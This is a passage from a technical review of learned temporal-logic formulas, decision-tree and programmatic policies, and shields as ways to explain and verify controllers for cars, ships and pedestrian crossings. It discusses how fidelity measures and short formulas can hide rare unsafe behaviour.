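The last two drives differ only by two centimetres in height. In the last one the other car is slightly further up the hill, which if anything suggests it hasn't stopped, yet the result changes to "pedestrian". This can happen because the algorithm chose B using only the drives that satisfy A, and C using only the drives that don't, and doesn't check that the two branches make sense together. Whether such drives are possible depends on the shape of the hill, which the formula doesn't include. On a flat road *z* would always be 0, so A would always hold and C would never matter.

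The numbers come from an optimiser, and the formula from one of several splits of the data into training and test drives. In a later paper, Aasi, Vasile and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees*, give two more formulas for the same scenario:

| Formula | Method | Method's average test error |
|---|---|---|
| F[370,485](*y* ≤ 14.01 ∧ *v* > 7.45) | their new one | 0% |
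| F[474,499](*z* < 1.2) ∧ F[0,499](*v* > 8.97) | the one by Bombara's group | 1% |

The speed threshold is 3.31, 7.45 or 8.97, depending on the formula. All of these can work because drives with a pedestrian are so different from drives without one. If the cars always come within 12 metres of each other when there is a pedestrian and never within 20 metres otherwise, any threshold between 12 and 20 classifies every drive correctly. There is then no safety reason for the threshold to be 14.01 rather than 15.

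The 1.69 formula separates two sets of recordings, so it doesn't describe a policy either. It contains nothing about what the self-driving car does when it detects a pedestrian, so a reviewer can't use it to decide whether the car is safe. It also needs data up to sample 491 of 500, and each simulation ends when the car is within 8 metres of the intersection, so a car that waited for the result might not have room to brake.

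### Making the formulas shorter

Aasi and colleagues' later method is designed to produce more readable formulas. If two neighbouring questions in the tree both have the form "at every moment", the algorithm tries merging them into one question with a single interval, and keeps the merged version if it separates the data better. It also grows several small trees. If any of them classify all the training data correctly, it keeps only the one of those with the fewest logical and temporal operators.

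On the ship data, one resulting formula is

F[28,53](*x* ≤ 30.85) ∧ G[2,26](*y* > 21.31 ∧ *x* > 11.10)

The formula means that the ship gets close to the harbour at some point in the second half of the recording, and stays away from the island before that. With three trees, the method made no errors on the test voyages, while the older one had an error rate of 1.5% and produced a longer formula with five separate conditions. A shorter formula therefore doesn't have to be less accurate. The newer method did take longer to run, about 33 minutes instead of 33 seconds.

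If no single tree is perfect, the algorithm classifies recordings by a weighted vote of the trees, but it joins their formulas with "and". The vote and the combined formula can therefore disagree. If three trees have equal weights and only two accept a voyage, the vote accepts it but the formula is false. The paper attaches the weights to the formula, but a reader who applies the usual meaning of "and" would predict the wrong result.

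### Formulas from demonstrations

With LTL, people usually choose the predicates and the algorithm only has to combine them. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) infers LTL formulas from demonstrations of a task. It has no second group of recordings, so it compares the demonstrations with random behaviour in the same environment.

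The algorithm scores a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to skip for the remaining steps to satisfy it, with later steps counting less. If the formula is "the room is always clean" and the room is dirty for three steps, the cost is about 3. A good formula has a much lower cost for the demonstrator than for an agent that acts at random. The algorithm searches for formulas that score well and are short.

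In one test, a vacuum-cleaning robot pursued the goal G((X *vacuum*) U *clean*), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In each of 20 runs, the algorithm returned G *clean* and G F *clean* but not the original formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that G *clean* may be the better description, because it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour.

But the room is never clean in the demonstrations, so G *clean* is false at every recorded step. The robot vacuums four times and recharges twice, and one unit of dirt is still left at the end. The formula is a guess about what the robot was trying to achieve, not a description of what it does. It also leaves out that the robot returns to its charger when it has one unit of battery left, which a reviewer might well want to know.

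Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, look for a short formula that accepts one set of traces and rejects another. They use such formulas to describe a system's behaviour and to recognise individual agents by how they perform a task. Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, present a method that describes the differences between two sets of plans, whereas most earlier methods summarised one set. Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, also learns formulas that distinguish one agent from others, and calls them "(partial) descriptions" of the agent's policy.

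A formula that separates two controllers is only a partial description of them, so it can omit unsafe behavior that they share. Suppose a neural network at a pedestrian crossing always turns on the walk light within 20 seconds of a button press, and the old controller always takes at least 40. The formula "the walk light comes on within 20 seconds" separates them perfectly. If both controllers occasionally give cars a green light while the walk light is on, including that fault in the formula wouldn't help separate them, so an algorithm that looks for a short separating formula is likely to leave it out.

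Learning from a single set of traces has a different problem, which is that the formula "true" always fits because it accepts everything. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, therefore limit the size of the formula and look for one that allows as little as possible. If a robot delivers every object one step after picking it up, such a method might return "the robot delivers at the next step". The traces don't show whether a delivery two steps later would also be fine.

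### Turning a network into a tree or a program

A decision tree can also choose actions. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a tree to imitate a neural network. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree and record the situations it gets into. (In the first round, run the network.)
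2. Label each situation with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which situations where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on this sample.

VIPER runs the tree rather than the network because a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations the network would have avoided, and the tree has to handle them. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

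The weight of a situation in the third step is the network's estimate of how well things will go from there, minus its estimate for the worst action. Suppose nobody is near the crossing, and the network's estimates are 10 for giving the cars a green light and 9.8 for giving them a red one. The weight is 0.2. If somebody is on the crossing and the estimates are 10 for red and −90 for green, the weight is 100, so this situation is 500 times as likely as the first to appear in the sample.

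According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier method that ignores how serious each mistake is, but better trees of the same kind can be found. VIPER's trees can still be too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 endpoints, while one with 15 levels can have 32,768.

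In programmatic reinforcement learning, the policy is a short program. For the crossing, it might be:

```
if person_on_crossing:       cars := red
else if longest_wait > 25:   cars := red
else:                        cars := green
```

Researchers decide which conditions and operations the programming language offers, and an algorithm searches for a program that performs well or imitates a network. According to the same 2024 paper, methods that learn explainable policies without a network to imitate need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model that tries to explain the policy. A program that is good enough to use is the best support for the claim that learned policies can be readable, because its text is the policy. A traffic engineer who thinks that 25 seconds is too long can change the number. A tool can also easily check a program or tree of this size. To show that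 cars never get a green light while somebody is crossing, it only has to check that the conditions at each endpoint that gives cars green exclude a person on the crossing.

However, something has to compute `person_on_crossing`. The 2024 paper notes that recent methods for video games assume a neural network that turns the image into a list of objects. A real crossing might use a camera and a similar network. If that network doesn't recognise somebody in a wheelchair as a person, the program gives the cars a green light, and a reviewer won't find anything wrong with the program's three lines.

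### How 99% agreement can hide the dangerous case

If the network keeps running and the tree is only a description of it, the tree's fidelity becomes important. A common measure is the probability that the two choose the same action in a situation *s* drawn from some distribution *D*:

fidelity = Pr(tree(*s*) = network(*s*)), with *s* drawn from *D*

Suppose researchers record 10,000 moments at a busy crossing and extract the tree "if somebody is on the crossing, cars get red, otherwise green".

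| Situation | Moments | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the crossing | 5,000 | green | green |
| Somebody walking | 4,900 | red | red |
| Somebody in a wheelchair | 100 | red | green |

The fidelity is 99%. A reviewer would approve the tree, and the network would give cars green every time somebody crosses in a wheelchair.

A tree-learning algorithm could easily produce this result. The network chooses red in 98% of the 5,000 moments when somebody is on the crossing. Aasi and colleagues stop dividing a group once 95% of it has the same label, and an algorithm with that rule would stop here. This makes the tree shorter and easier to read, but it omits the branch that a reviewer most needs to see.

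VIPER's weights wouldn't necessarily help, because they come from the network's own estimates. A network that gives cars green in this situation doesn't estimate that green is disastrous, so the danger gets little extra weight.

Testing a tree on more ordinary traffic is an inefficient way to find rare disagreements with the network. A tree that disagrees with the network in more than 1% of situations has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests. To get the same assurance that the disagreement rate is no higher than one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests. Measuring fidelity separately for the situations that matter makes more sense. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, matched their table much better when no turn was necessary than when one was. But researchers can only measure fidelity separately for situations they have thought of, such as encounters with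 wheelchair users.

The calculation changes if engineers run the tree instead of the network. In this example the tree is safer than the network it imitates, so its disagreement with the network is an improvement. Engineers who run the tree need to know how well it performs and whether its sensors work.

### Readability scores without readers

Bombara, Aasi, and Kasenberg and Scheutz all call their formulas interpretable, but none of their papers reports a test with outside readers. The closest evidence is the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, who included decision trees because algorithms like those of Bombara and Aasi produce them. Trees didn't improve accuracy. Participants disagreed more about trees than about the other formats, with some finding them the hardest to use and others the easiest.

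In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues instead calculate interpretability. They train a small decision tree for each neuron in a robot's network to predict its response, then compute three scores, including how consistent a neuron's response is for each path through its tree and how clearly each path corresponds to a single neuron. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, only the score for matching paths to neurons had a substantial correlation with measures of how short the explanations were (0.43 to 0.51). For the other two scores, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.16. Even the best score therefore predicts explanation length only moderately well, and a short explanation isn't necessarily easy to understand.

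### Starting from a human-written formula

People can also write the formula first and make the policy follow it. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the standard way to do this when the environment is known. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the agent is satisfying it. For G(*press* → F *walk*), the automaton needs only two states, "nobody is waiting" and "somebody is waiting". A planner combines these with the states of the crossing and looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, which here means returning to "nobody is waiting" again and again.

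The highest possible probability of satisfying a formula may still be low. In another of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, the goal is to be in a good state at every step, but each attempt to reach one succeeds only 1% of the time, so even the best policy violates the formula almost immediately. A reader can learn from the formula what the agent was trying to do, but needs separate evidence of how often it succeeds.

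A shield is stricter. It is a program that checks each action before the policy carries it out and replaces any action that could make a violation unavoidable. For example, a vacuum robot whose battery must never reach zero might be three moves from its charger with four units of battery left, using one unit per move. It can go straight back and arrive with one unit, but if it first moves one step further away, it will have only three units for the four moves back. The shield has to block that step, even though the battery isn't empty yet.

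The robot's policy can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the shield. But the guarantee holds only if the shield's model of the robot is correct. If a thick carpet doubles the energy per move, the robot in this example gets stuck on its way back. The guarantee also covers only the battery, so a reviewer can read the whole formula without learning anything about how the robot behaves around stairs or pets.

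### Who chooses the predicates

The methods leave people with different things to check:

| Method | Who chooses the predicates | Who combines them | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL from recordings | optimiser (thresholds and times) | algorithm | the numbers, the formula and its fidelity |
| LTL from demonstrations | people | algorithm | the formula and its fidelity |
| Tree that replaces a network | algorithm (thresholds) | algorithm | the numbers and the whole tree |
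| Program that replaces a network | people (building blocks) and algorithm (numbers) | algorithm | the program and its inputs |
| Shield | people | people | the formula, the model and behaviour outside the formula |

A signalling engineer can judge "the points are locked" more easily than "*z* is below 1.69", because the engineer already has a reason to care about the points. That favours methods in which people supply the predicates. Engineers can also write a template such as "the engine speed settles below *v* within τ seconds" and use an optimiser to find *v* and τ. Bombara and colleagues object that templates only work if the engineers already know what kind of property they are looking for, so they can't learn anything new about the system. Their own algorithm found the ships that never reach the harbour, although nobody had specified that behaviour in advance.

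In Roy and Huang's compromise, people choose the predicates and label example traces, and the algorithm finds the formula. In their 2026 experiments with a simulated user, the algorithm found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, up to 5.1 million of them. Beyond the initial ten labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any trace was allowed and 2.5 more when traces had to be possible in a given environment. Real users would probably need to provide more labels because they make mistakes.

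The user also has to choose the right predicates at the start. If the only predicates are *pickup* and *deliver*, no number of labels will produce a rule about whom the robot may bump into on the way.
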